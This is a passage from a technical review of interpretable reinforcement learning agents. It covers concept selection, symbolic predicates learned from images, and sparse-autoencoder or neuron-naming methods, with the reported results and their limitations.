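Raman and colleagues tested the method in CartPole, Pong, Boxing, MiniGrid (a grid world with a key and a door) and Glucose, in which the agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. They kept a quarter of the candidate concepts in each environment and trained with six random seeds. They compared DRS with three simpler ways to choose concepts: at random, by how evenly each concept splits the states, and by how much each concept alone explains differences in action values. The table gives DRS's lead over the best of these three.

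| Environment | Concepts kept | Lead with perfect predictors | Lead after correcting half the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3 of 12 | 159% | 40% |
| MiniGrid | 11 of 44 | 28% | 87% |
| Glucose | a quarter | 44% | not tested |
| Boxing | a quarter | 5% | 0.5% |
| Pong | 57 of 228 | none (did poorly) | 4% |

The percentages depend partly on how the researchers scaled the rewards. In Glucose, for example, they set the zero point at −20 after looking at how the policies performed, and a different zero point would change the 44%. The lead also varied with the number of concepts. In CartPole it was 32% with two concepts and 159% with three, and in MiniGrid it was 96% with seven and 28% with eleven.

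The researchers don't explain the poor result in Pong. One possible reason is that Q-distance also counts differences in value that don't affect the choice of action. If every action is worth 0.5 more in one state than in another, their Q-distance is 0.5, even though the agent should act the same way in both. DRS may use part of a limited list to separate such states.

With learned, imperfect predictors, DRS and DRS-log performed best or close to it in all four environments tested. In CartPole, both did at least 58% better than the alternatives. In these tests, however, the policy received the predictor's unrounded scores instead of yes-or-no values, so it could distinguish states that the theory treats as identical.

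Another test started from 312 attributes of birds in photographs, from which people had earlier selected the 112 that Koh and colleagues used. DRS selected the same 112, but the simple rule of choosing the attributes that vary most did too, so this result is little evidence for the idea of decision relevance. With 80 attributes, DRS performed within 0.6% of the manual list.

### More concepts or more accurate ones?

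Agents earned higher returns with more concepts and more accurate predictors. In CartPole, on a scale from 0 to 100, agents with only two concepts never scored above 38, and agents with 85% accurate predictors never scored above 43. Agents with three concepts and 95% accuracy scored 77. In MiniGrid, 95% accuracy was enough for a score of 93, but not for near-optimal performance in Pong or Glucose.

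The training curves for MiniGrid suggest that more accurate predictors helped the agent learn faster and that more concepts raised its final performance. This fits the theory, because more training cannot make up for a distinction the concepts miss. The CartPole results were too noisy to show this clearly.

A well-chosen list of concepts might also make a person's corrections during play more useful. To test this, Raman and colleagues weakened the predictors, then had a program correct a random half of the concepts. DRS got the highest reward in all four environments, as the table shows.

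The DRS agent earned the most even before any corrections, so its 40% lead in CartPole doesn't measure the effect of the corrections. Correcting half the concepts there raised its return by only 7%, and correcting three quarters raised it by 30%. DRS-log could do worse after corrections, because it had selected its concepts to suit the predictor's original errors.

### A short list or a sufficient one?

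The closest thing to a measured limit on the number of concepts comes from research on image classifiers. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked 125 people to use explanations made of named concepts. Participants recognised 72% of the concepts in an image when the list had 8 entries and 57% when it had 32. Most wanted no more than 32 concepts. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) still uses these results to judge whether explanations are short enough.

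The limit may not carry over directly, because a person watching an agent can read each concept's value instead of finding the concept in a picture. Still, 57 concepts are a lot to follow while the ball is moving, and Pong has only a few relevant quantities.

The list is long because each concept is a threshold, such as "paddle height above 0", and a single number can replace many thresholds. The LICORICE agents balanced a pole using four numbers and did as well as agents given the true values. The number of concepts alone is therefore a poor measure of readability, and a designer can sometimes shorten a list without losing information by using richer concepts.

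A list can also suit the agent without giving a person a natural description. In MiniGrid, DRS kept on average three of the four concepts for the direction the agent faces, which is enough to work out the fourth. It kept one of the five concepts for the key's vertical position and none for its horizontal position. Someone reading the list would learn whether the key was in one particular row, but not where in that row.

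Some concepts on a fixed list matter only part of the time. Jong and Stone trained 25 agents on Taxi and tested statistically whether the same action was best in a given state whatever the passenger's destination. The destination made no difference anywhere on the map while the passenger waited in one corner, but it mattered almost everywhere once the passenger was in the taxi. A display could therefore hide the destination until pickup, even though it must stay on the policy's list of concepts.

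A shorter list of concepts is easier to read and can also make learning easier. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh (2015) explain in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that grouping states more finely approximates the real problem better but makes the model harder to estimate from limited data.

Even with unlimited data, an extra distinction can make value estimates worse. Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues prove this in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes* with an example of 100 states, where 99 have a value of 1 and one has a value of 0. Putting all of them in one group gives an estimate close to 1, which is badly wrong for only one state. A second grouping splits off ten states, made up of the bad state and nine good states that lead one to the next. Averaging the transitions within this group makes it seem likely that any of the ten will end badly, so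 the estimate for all ten drops to 0.5. The average error over the 100 states rises from about 0.02 to 0.05. The harm comes from the averaging, since an added concept never increases $\varepsilon$ and a policy can always ignore it.

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) reports that more interpretable policies don't necessarily perform worse and sometimes perform better. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), however, learns policies as short programs and limits their depth to four, because larger programs perform better but are hard to understand. Raman and colleagues' policies don't have this limit because they are neural networks, with two layers of 256 units in Pong. A person can read the inputs to these networks but not the rule that turns them into an action.

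### What selection can't supply

DRS can choose only from the candidate concepts it receives, which people or a language model must still write. If none of the candidates separates two states that need different actions, no selection of them will separate those states either.

The method also needs a trained agent's value estimates, so it can help build a readable agent only after an ordinary agent has learned the task. The estimates don't have to be perfect. If they are off by at most $\delta$, the strict version of DRS increases $\varepsilon$ by at most $4\delta$. In MiniGrid, the tested version still led to optimal play when the ordinary agent had trained for only 100,000 steps.

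A harder problem is that DRS can't tell apart two concepts that nearly always occur together. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that "opponent above my paddle" divides the states almost the same way as "ball above my paddle". Both kinds of information were among the 228 candidates, and the selection rule doesn't favour the ball, so a person still has to check the chosen list for misleading concepts.

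An agent can learn a small sufficient state without a list of candidate concepts if the state's components don't need names. In *Action-Sufficient State Representation Learning for Control with Structural Constraints*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) train a world model that also learns which components influence each other and the reward. They keep a component if it directly affects the next reward or affects another component that they keep. In Pong, this rule would keep the ball's horizontal position because scoring a point depends on it, and the ball's velocity because it determines the next position.

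Training encourages the kept components to carry information about future reward, penalises the others for doing so, and adds a penalty for each component kept. In a car-racing game, this reduced 32 components to 21. When the researchers replaced the game's background with unrelated video, their agents scored 938 and 954, while Dreamer, a predecessor of DreamerV3, scored 621. In a shooting game where the goal is to stay alive, their agent survived about 400 steps longer on average than Hausknecht and Stone's recurrent network.

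This state may be larger than good decisions require. The method keeps any variable that affects the reward, even one that adds a bonus regardless of what the agent does. The components also have no names, and even in the linear case that Huang and colleagues analyse, the data determine them only up to a rotation. A person would have to read 21 numbers, each of which could be as arbitrary a mixture as $u$ and $v$.

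## Can images be turned into symbols or sentences?

A list of concepts describes a situation but not how actions change it. Planning, a branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions that reach a goal, describes both with predicates, which are true-or-false statements about objects, such as "the key is held". Most planning programs need a person to write the predicates, but the methods below learn them, some directly from images.

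### A key and a door

Suppose an image shows an agent beside a key, with a closed door across the room. The encoder works out from the pixels which of five statements are true. The agent then picks up the key, goes to the door and opens it.

| Statement | First image | After picking up | After going to the door | After opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent beside key | true | false | false | false |
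| Hand empty | true | false | false | false |
| Key held | false | true | true | true |
| Agent beside door | false | false | true | true |
| Door open | false | false | false | true |

A rule called an operator describes each action. Its preconditions are the statements that must be true or false before the agent can act. Its effects are the statements that the action adds (makes true) or deletes (makes false). "Pick up" requires "agent beside key" and "hand empty", adds "key held", and deletes the two statements it required. "Open" requires "key held" and "agent beside door", and adds "door open". If $s$ is the set of true statements, the set after action $a$ is

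$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}_a) \cup \text{add}_a.$$

Everything the operator doesn't mention stays as it was. This format is called STRIPS, after a planning program from 1971. A person can read both the state and the reason an action is unavailable. In the first image, for example, the agent can't open the door because it has no key and is standing in the wrong place.

A predicate can also have slots for objects, so "Held(x)" can describe any object. With fixed statements such as "key held", a second key would need another symbol.

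### Symbols that nobody named

Connecting symbols to sensor data is called the symbol grounding problem. In *Towards Deep Symbolic Reinforcement Learning*, Garnelo, Arulkumaran and Shanahan (2016) proposed having a neural network produce the symbols and a separate symbolic component choose the actions. They tested a prototype on a simple game in which the agent gains a point for touching a cross and loses one for touching a circle.

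The prototype first trains an autoencoder on 5,000 random images. It treats the places that activate the network most strongly as objects and assigns the same type to objects with similar activations. It then tracks the objects from frame to frame and records how the types and relative positions of nearby objects change. In a version of the game with random layouts, an agent that learned from these records did far better than an ordinary deep network. The types have no names, but a person can easily match them to three shapes on a plain background.

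*Classical Planning in Deep Latent Space* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) introduced Latplan, which learns from pairs of images that show a scene before and after an action. Its autoencoder compresses each image into a list of zeros and ones without looking for objects, and Latplan treats each entry as a proposition that is true or false. It also learns operators that change these propositions. Given a start image and a goal image, Latplan finds a plan and decodes each step back into a picture.

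A person can follow the pictures but not the symbols. In a longer paper with the same title, Asai, Kajino and colleagues (2021) print part of a model for a sliding-tile puzzle. The model has 200 propositions, named z0 to z199, and one of its actions requires z36 to be true and z16 to be false. *Plausibility-Based Heuristics for Latent Space Classical Planning* (2023) notes that an agent can't directly interpret or execute a plan written in these symbols.

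Making a symbol discrete doesn't give it a human meaning. In the key-and-door example, one could replace "door open" with the statement "either the key is held or the door is open, but not both". This loses no information, because "key held" and the new statement together determine whether the door is open. It also fits the STRIPS format, since picking up the key adds the statement and opening the door deletes it. The new statement is the discrete counterpart of the rotated components $u$ and $v$.

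### STRIPS-WM: symbols from images and actions

*STRIPS-WM* (Ajith and Chamzas, 2026) describes a three-stage method that learns symbols from images taken before and after each action, along with a number that identifies the action. The robot is not told which objects exist or what the actions do.

1. An encoder turns each image into a short discrete code. One network learns to predict the next code from the current code and the action, and another learns to identify the action from the codes before and after. Images with the same code count as one state, so the recorded steps form a map of states connected by actions.
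2. A solver gives each state on the map a list of true-or-false values and gives each action one operator. The operators should reproduce every recorded step. They should also rule out actions that the robot never took in a given state. Among the solutions that do this best, the solver prefers those with few effects, and then those with few preconditions.
3. A classifier learns to predict the true-or-false values from an image, so that the robot can describe images it hasn't seen before.

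The recorded steps contain only actions that worked, so operators with no preconditions would fit them perfectly. To prevent this, the solver has to rule out untried actions. When Ajith and Chamzas removed this requirement in the two table-setting tasks, the solver gave every image one of only two lists of values, and planning success fell to 0%. The requirement is a guess, because an action the robot never tried might have worked, so the solver can make exceptions, with a penalty.

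| Task | Actions | Recorded steps | True states | Learned states | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking three identical blocks | 18 | 5,000 | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Setting a table, simulated | 70 | 12,000 | 101 | 101 | 35 |
| Setting a table, real images | 64 | 3,000 | 71 | 71 | 35 |

In the task with real images, the first stage produced 111 states instead of 71, and the solver merged the duplicates. The method then found a correct plan for every pair of start and goal images in that task and in block stacking, whatever the distance between them. In the simulated table-setting task, it succeeded less often on longer plans. Four other methods, including a version of Latplan, got worse much faster as plans grew longer.

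The solver can merge duplicates, but it can't separate states that the encoder doesn't distinguish. Latplan's encoder distinguished only 13 of the 16 block arrangements. Plans based on that encoder succeeded in 67 of 600 cases without the solver and 113 with it.

### What the learned symbols mean

STRIPS-WM's symbols are called b0, b1 and so on, and Ajith and Chamzas point out that they have no shared meaning across tasks. The researchers added readable names only to the actions. For block stacking, the printed operators are short enough to decode by hand, and six of the nine symbols have simple meanings. Three are true when a particular stack has at least two blocks, and the other three when a particular stack has all three blocks.

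The other symbols are harder to name. For example, b2 is true when the three stacks hold two, one and no blocks, but false when they hold one, two and none. No single symbol records whether the robot is holding a block, which is one of the first things a person would want to know. Every pick-up changes whether the robot is holding a block, but one pick-up operator changes only b8 and another changes only b7, so a person would have to infer it from several symbols.

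The table-setting model is even less readable. Its operator for picking up the banana from one place sets ten symbols, whereas a person might need only "banana at place 7", "banana held" and "hand empty". The solver is set up to favour few effects and preconditions, which keeps the rules short where possible, but nothing in the method favours symbols that people already use.

### Names from a language model

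*Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents UniPred, which uses a language model to propose predicates and recorded demonstrations to correct them. The language model (GPT-4o in the main experiments) receives a description of the robot's actions, a few given predicates and some demonstrations. For each new predicate, it proposes which actions make the predicate true, which make it false and which leave it unchanged.

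UniPred then trains a classifier on unlabeled images to decide when the predicate is true. If an action adds the predicate, the classifier should output "false" before the action and "true" after it. If an action leaves the predicate unchanged, the two outputs should match.

A wrong proposal leads to contradictions. Suppose the language model proposes that walking deletes "key held". When the agent takes two steps, the image between them comes after one step and before the other, so the classifier must label it both "false" and "true". The best it can do is give a probability of 0.5, for an error of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ on that image. UniPred typically accepts a predicate only if the error is below about 0.005. Otherwise, it gives the language model a score based on the error, and the model proposes a different set of effects.

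UniPred selects the accepted predicates that help reproduce the demonstrated plans. It can also combine predicates into statements such as "no toy is on the table", which must be true before the robot wipes the table.

Across four simulated tasks, UniPred solved 94.2% of test problems with this cycle of proposals and corrections, but only 25.0% when it used the language model's first proposals without refining them. Most of the simulated tasks started from given object data, such as positions or three-dimensional point clouds. Two tasks with a real robot started from camera images, and a detector cut out each object. The table shows how often each method produced a correct plan for new arrangements in these two tasks.

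| Method | Cleaning a table | Retrieving objects from clutter |
|---|---|---|
| UniPred | 92.0% | 98.0% |
| IVNTR, with UniPred's selection step | 90.0% | 96.0% |
| Correct predicates, judged by a vision-language model | 33.3% | 18.0% |
| Same, with some true values supplied | 73.3% | 87.3% |
| Vision-language model plans directly, with hand-written constraints | 11.3% | 30.0% |

IVNTR is an earlier method that searches for effects without a language model. It did almost as well as UniPred here, so the language model mainly speeds up learning. In the three simulated tasks where both methods worked, UniPred learned three to four times faster than IVNTR.

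The names help the search, but they don't determine what the classifiers learn. When Wang and colleagues removed the names of actions and known predicates from the prompt, average test success fell only from 92.3% to 91.9%, but learning took more than three times as long. Because the classifiers learn only from the proposed effects, a predicate called "hand empty" could track anything that changes at the same moments, such as the width of the gripper. Some names are also awkward, such as "P_toy_table_0", which appears to mean that a toy is on the table. The experiments measured planning and the classifiers' accuracy, but not whether people understood the predicates.

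### When the name is the question

*SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025) connects names and values more directly. The robot starts with images and a set of skills, but no predicates. It tries the skills and looks for a success and a failure that its current predicates don't distinguish. A foundation model, GPT-5, compares the images and proposes a predicate that might explain the difference. The same model then judges from each image whether the predicate is true.

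The value answers a question that a person can read, although the answer may be wrong. In a simulated kitchen, SkillWrapper solved 74% of easy problems and 40% of hard ones, compared with 81% and 58% for operators written by an expert. When the foundation model invented predicates in batches, without these contrasting pairs, the figures were 23% and 2%. Yang and colleagues call the learned representations human-interpretable, but their main experiments test planning rather than whether people understand the representations.

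*ExoPredicator* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) represents each predicate as a short Python program that can query a vision-language model. The agent starts with tracked object data, images and some basic predicates. It also learns about events that unfold without further action, such as water heating in a kettle. STRIPS operators don't model such events, so they are a poor fit for Pong, where the ball moves whatever the agent does.

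Readable rules can make a gap in the agent's knowledge easy to find. ExoPredicator failed some problems in a task that involved filling jugs and boiling water. The researchers found it had learned that water spills when no jug is under the tap, but not that water also spills when the jug is full.

| Method | Starts from | Who names the symbols | What decides whether a symbol is true |
|---|---|---|---|
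| Latplan | Images | Nobody | Encoder trained to reconstruct images |
| STRIPS-WM | Images and action numbers | Nobody | Classifier trained on the solver's values |
| UniPred | Object data, or objects cut out of images | Language model | Classifier trained on proposed effects |
| SkillWrapper | Images | Foundation model | The foundation model's answer |
| ExoPredicator | Tracked objects and images | Language model | Program that can query a vision-language model |

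### Sentences as the state

An agent can receive a description in ordinary language, such as "the ball is above your paddle and moving towards you", instead of a fixed list of predicates. In some tasks the state is already text. *An Overview of Natural Language State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives text-based games and dialogue as examples. In other tasks, a program or model has to describe an image first.

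*Language is Power* (2019) compares written descriptions with images as input for agents in ViZDoom, a test environment based on the shooting game Doom. Agents given descriptions learned faster, performed better and were more robust. The descriptions had already picked out the relevant objects, which may explain the advantage, so the result doesn't show that sentences are better than other readable states. Comparing descriptions with lists of the same objects would test whether the sentences themselves help.

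A description can leave out something the agent needs. The Pong sentence above, for example, doesn't mention whether the ball is moving up or down. Omissions are also ambiguous in ordinary language. Asai and colleagues explain that a complete planning state treats every unlisted proposition as false, so leaving out "key held" means that the agent has no key. If a sentence doesn't mention the key, the agent may or may not have it.

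False statements can be just as damaging. In the table-cleaning task, the vision-language model GPT-4o was given a set of correct predicates and judged whether each was true, which amounts to writing a short description of the image. Plans based on its answers succeeded 33.3% of the time. When Wang and colleagues corrected its answers about whether the robot was near the box, success rose to 73.3%. Current models may make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o.

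A person can check a description against the image and correct any errors. It is harder to tell which words affected the action, because a neural network usually turns the text back into unlabeled numbers before the policy uses it.

### What symbols leave out

A predicate such as "the red block is on the blue block" is true whether the red block is centred or about to fall. Dogangun, Kilic and colleagues (2026) measured this loss of detail in *Bilevel Planning with Learned Symbolic Abstractions from Interaction Data*. They trained networks to predict how a simulated robot's actions would move two to four blocks, starting from the blocks' positions and types rather than images. The average error was 3.34 cm when the information had to pass through true-or-false symbols, and 2.01 cm when the same network could use values between 0 and 1.

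One list of symbols can describe many physical arrangements, so the same action can have different results in what appears to be the same state. Planning with only the most common result succeeded in 62% of one-action problems and 22% of five-action problems. Considering less common results too raised these figures to 72% and 29%.

The researchers then used the more precise network to check each symbolic plan. The network simulates the plan using the blocks' positions and rejects it if the blocks would end up too far from the goal. Plans that passed the check succeeded 94% of the time, and 91% of the rejected plans would have failed. If no plan passes, the system searches for one using positions instead of symbols. The combined system did about as well as one that always used positions, and symbols alone were enough for about 60% of the problems.

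UniPred also keeps continuous data about objects alongside its symbolic predicates. The predicates determine which object to pick up next, and a separate model uses the continuous data to choose details such as where to grip it. A person who reads only the predicates can therefore follow the plan but can't see why a particular grip failed.

Symbols can also fail when a situation fits none of them. In simulation, STRIPS-WM's classifier was at least 99.7% accurate on images of the 101 table arrangements it covered. But when the robot dropped an object between two places, the classifier became unreliable and the robot couldn't recover. No combination of its symbols described an object between places, though a list of object positions could have.

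## Can features that a network learned by itself be given meanings?

Training fills most agents' hidden layers with whatever numbers help them earn reward. Because these agents aren't given a list of concepts or predicates, people have to work out what the numbers mean afterwards. They can start by examining one neuron at a time, as Hausknecht and Stone did when they found a unit that responded to missed balls, but many neurons don't have a single meaning.

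### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

*ESSI* (2026), a paper on searching for concepts in an image model, points out that a single neuron often responds to seemingly unrelated concepts. A common explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons. If those concepts rarely occur together, the network can represent each one as a pattern across several neurons, and the patterns seldom interfere. Researchers call this superposition.

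Suppose a Pong agent has two neurons for three events:

| Event | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ball hits a paddle | 1 | 0 |
| Ball hits a wall | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Someone scores | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 changes with all three events and neuron 2 with two of them. Neither neuron has a simple name, but each pattern does.

Features can be hard to interpret even when few neurons are active. Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained Pong agents on pixels but left their image-processing layers at random initial values. These agents used only 1 to 3 of the 64 neurons in the next layer when the game was deterministic, and 5 to 11 when it randomly repeated actions. Agents that trained all their layers used 55 to 64. Returning the ball normally takes several variables, so a single active neuron must combine them,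 unless the agent has memorised a fixed routine, which a deterministic game allows.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the patterns. Researchers record a trained network's activations and train a second, small network to rewrite each one as a longer list of features, most of them zero. If $h$ is the original activation, the features $f$ and the reconstruction $\hat h$ are

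$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d f + b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the pattern for one feature. Training minimises

$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, as in an ordinary autoencoder. The second is a penalty that encourages fewer active features. *Llama Scope* (2024) describes this penalty as a common choice. Many newer versions drop it and keep only the largest few features.

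In the Pong example, let the three patterns be the rows of $W_e$ and the columns of $W_d$, with no biases. A wall bounce of strength 2 gives $h = (-1, 1.73)$. Multiplying this by the three patterns gives −1, 2 and −1, so $f = (0, 2, 0)$, and the decoder returns $h$ exactly. It would also return $h$ from $(1, 3, 1)$, because the three patterns add up to zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.2 for $(0, 2, 0)$ and 0.5 for $(1, 3, 1)$, so training favours the first, which has only one active feature.

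The method depends on events rarely coinciding. If the ball hits a paddle and a wall at once, $h$ is $(0.5, 0.87)$ and the features are $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$, so both events appear, but at half their true strength.

The penalty can also favor $x$ and $y$ over the rotated components $u$ and $v$, which reconstruction alone can't do. When $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 0, $u$ and $v$ are both 0.71, so their total penalty is 1.41 times as large. But this works only if the variables are usually zero. If both always vary and follow a normal distribution, the average penalty is the same for either pair. Sparse autoencoders should therefore be better at finding events, such as bounces, than positions, such as the ball's height.

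The features still have no names. *RAVEL* (2024), a benchmark for interpretability methods, notes that sparse autoencoders don't produce features with obvious meanings.

### A game with two hidden rules

One way to find names is to write down some concepts and look for features that match them. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with an agent that sorts nine objects into four buckets. In each game, one of two hidden rules determines the right bucket for each shape:

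| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

The only feedback the agent gets is whether the game accepts each move. Since the rules differ for every shape, one move is enough to tell them apart. The trained agent often tries one rule and switches if the game rejects the move. Its input is a list of symbols for the objects and past moves, so it doesn't have to recognise anything in an image.

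The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the agent's hidden states, with an added loss term that made the features predict the agent's preferences among actions. They then matched features to eight concepts: which of four shapes and which of four buckets the agent had chosen. A feature qualified for a concept if the concept was present in at least 80% of the feature's active moments (a precision of at least 0.8). Recall, or coverage, is the share of decisions involving the concept in which at least one qualifying feature was active.

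| Concepts | Recall | Precision of the qualifying features as a group |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen shape | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Chosen bucket | 1.000 | 0.513 |
| All eight | 0.892 | 0.617 |

The perfect recall for buckets is less impressive because the group's precision is only 0.513. Suppose five features are each active in 100 decisions, the same 80 correct ones and a different 20 wrong ones. Each feature has a precision of 0.8, but someone who read "bucket 2" whenever any of the five was active would do so in 180 decisions and be right in only 80 of them, or 44%.

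These concepts also describe the agent's move and not its situation, so, like the "best move" component in the first section, they don't explain why the agent chose that move. Some individual features are more informative. One was most active at the start of games, when the agent put a circle in bucket 1, and these moves succeeded about half the time. This pattern would fit an agent testing a rule. But the autoencoder analysed the games only afterwards, so the study can't show whether the agent used the feature.

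### Naming neurons with logical formulas

*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) keeps the original neurons and looks for more complicated names for them. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, its name can include an "or". The agents in the study play Blackjack or land a simulated spacecraft, and they receive a few numbers, such as the player's card total or the craft's height, instead of images.

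The researchers first wrote simple true-or-false concepts, such as "total is 17" or "left leg on the ground". They counted a neuron as on whenever its activation was positive. To compare a neuron with a concept, they used the Jaccard score, which is the number of states in which the neuron is on and the concept is true, divided by the number in which at least one of these holds. If a neuron is on in 100 states, a concept is true in 100, and the two overlap in 80, the score is 80/120, or 0.67. A search then combined up to five concepts with "and", "or" and "not" to find the best match for each neuron.

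Some matches are easy to understand. One Blackjack neuron had a score of 0.92 for "total is between 17 and 21", and it raised the value of taking no more cards. One spacecraft neuron matched "left leg or right leg on the ground". Others are much harder to understand. Describing a neuron that influenced the left engine took a formula with five conditions on position, speed and angle.

A high score can also mean little. Another Blackjack neuron scored 0.89 for "total is not 9, 10 or 11". If those totals came up in 11% of states, a neuron that was always on would get the same score.

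To test the names, the researchers changed the agent's input. When they lowered a total from 20 to 14, the first neuron turned off and the agent took another card. They regard such results as strong support, but any sensible player would take a card at 14, whatever that neuron did. Turning off the neuron without changing the cards would have been a better test.

### Describing a robot's features from video

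When an agent's input consists of camera images, its designers have no ready list of input variables for naming features, but a vision-language model can propose descriptions. Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) tried this in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* with OpenVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. They recorded 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks and trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features, of which up to 64 could be active at once.

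Some features were closely tied to whether an attempt succeeded. Of the 30 attempts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed. For feature 1578, 28 of the top 30 succeeded. To describe a feature in a particular task, the vision-language model received the three clips in which the feature was most active and one successful demonstration. It produced descriptions such as "Gripper hovers close to the moka pot handle without moving the pot".

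The researchers then tested the descriptions on new clips. A model given only the description rated how well each clip fitted it. The score is the probability that a clip in which the feature is active ranks above one in which it isn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Twelve descriptions scored 0.76 on average, and descriptions taken from other features scored 0.58.

The descriptions therefore contain real information, but their quality varies:

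- A description of placing a book in a holder scored 0.97, but a different feature's description scored 0.92 on the same clips. It was accurate without being specific.
- A description of an open gripper approaching a pot scored 0.42, worse than guessing. A different feature's description scored 0.95.
- Feature 480 was active when the robot stalled near a pot in one task, and when it held a mug near a microwave in another.

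Each description has only about 24 clips, so the individual scores are uncertain by about 0.2. Rogers and colleagues treat each description as a hypothesis.

Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, looked for learned features whose activity changed at key moments, such as a grasp, and measured their effects. Setting one of these features to zero reduced OpenVLA's success rate from 68% to 49% on average, while zeroing randomly chosen features made almost no difference. In another robot model, strengthening one feature by half made the arm lift a bowl about 7 cm higher, and the arm still completed the task every time. Despite these effects, the researchers say that the meaning of individual features remains unclear.

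In one layer of OpenVLA, a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction captured 99.9% of the variance in the activations, but when the policy used the reconstruction in place of the original activations, the robot's success rate fell to zero. A list of features with a low reconstruction error may therefore still leave out something the policy depends on.

Coarser labels may be easier to get right. In *Beyond Task Success*, Mai, Zhu and Do (2026) trained a classifier on features they had checked by hand, then used it to label the features of seven robot policies as memorised, reactive or predictive. These labels show whether a feature concerns the present or the future, but not what it represents.

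### PRISM: concepts with effects but no names

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) turns the hidden states of a trained agent into discrete concepts. The agent plays Go on a 7-by-7 board. It receives the positions of the stones directly, and its encoder turns them into a list of 128 numbers. The K-means clustering algorithm sorts these lists into 64 groups of similar ones. Each group counts as a concept, with a name such as C16. A new policy then learns to play using only the current concept's number. It won 99.1% of games against GnuGo, a standard Go program, compared with 98.5% for the original agent.

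To check that the concepts affect play, Pravetz took 500 positions and gave the policy five wrong concepts for each. The move changed in 69.4% of these 2,500 trials. In the median position, it changed for four of the five wrong concepts.

This confirms that the new policy acts on its concepts, but its design made that almost certain. The concept is the policy's only input, so changing it changes the move unless both concepts lead to the same one. The 69.4% mainly measures how often two concepts lead to different moves. It is also not evidence about the original agent, which chose its moves from all 128 numbers and may not have divided positions into these groups.

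Pravetz also "removed" individual concepts by playing a random legal move whenever the concept was active. Removing C16, which was active in 15.4% of states, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Removing C47, which was active in 33.0%, lowered it by only 9.4 percentage points. How often a concept occurs is therefore a poor guide to how much it matters, and C16 is the best concept to study first in this agent.

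Pravetz doesn't name any of the 64 concepts, so anyone who wanted to know what C16 means would have to work it out. The positions in C16 might all involve a threatened group of stones, or they might have nothing in common that a Go player would recognise. The removal test can't distinguish these cases, because playing random moves in any set of critical positions would lose games, even if someone had picked the positions from a list of past defeats.

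The high win rate doesn't show that the concepts capture strategy either, because GnuGo is easy to exploit on such a small board. A second agent won 98% of its games even though its policy couldn't respond to the board, because its encoder put every position it encountered into the same group.

The method failed on the Atari game Breakout, where the agent sees pixels. The score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, the level of random play. Pravetz attributes the failure to groups that don't capture the ball's velocity, so a single group contains situations that need opposite moves. Pong would pose the same problem.

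### Concepts that form during training

Instead of interpreting a finished network, researchers can change its training so that it forms separate concepts from the start. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, did this for teams of agents in StarCraft battles and a food-gathering game. The agents receive numbers that describe their surroundings, such as the health of nearby units. From these and its memory, each agent computes 8 to 24 concepts that nobody has defined in advance. For each concept, the network produces one vector for "present", one for "absent" and a probability $p$, and mixes them:

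$$c = p\,c^{+} + (1 - p)\,c^{-}.$$

The agent estimates the value of its actions from these mixtures. A decoder must also rebuild the agent's observation from them. This requirement is meant to stop the concepts from becoming arbitrary codes. The teams played at least as well as teams trained with other leading methods. On complex maps, agents with eight concepts did much worse than agents with 24.

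Sun and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that people can interpret the concepts. The first is a two-dimensional plot in which the concept vectors form separate clusters. But the network computes each concept with its own set of weights, so the clusters might separate even if the concepts meant nothing to a person.

They also measured how strongly each concept affects the reconstruction of each part of the observation, such as the state of a particular enemy, and then assigned each part to one concept. The resulting chart shows fairly distinct blocks, which is some evidence that the concepts have separate meanings. However, the procedure assigns every part of the observation to a concept no matter how mixed the concepts are.

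Finally, they describe one battle in which concept 9, which they had linked to a particular enemy, became more active as the team counter-attacked. This suggests a meaning for the concept, but one battle can't show that the meaning holds in others. $p$ is also only part of each concept, because the two vectors change with the situation too. The researchers did not test whether people could use the concepts to understand or predict an agent's actions.

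In *LpWM*, Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026) train a version of LeWorldModel on images, with a representation that contains many exact zeros. The encoder's final step replaces negative numbers with zero, and a loss pushes the resulting values towards a distribution with many zeros. No second network is needed to find the sparse features.

In one test, a dot moved through zones that pushed it in different directions. Linear probes given only which features were active, not their sizes, identified the dot's zone with 94–99% accuracy. The sizes were a better guide to the dot's exact position. The set of active features changed sharply at zone borders even when the images didn't show them, so the model had learned the zones from how the dot moved.

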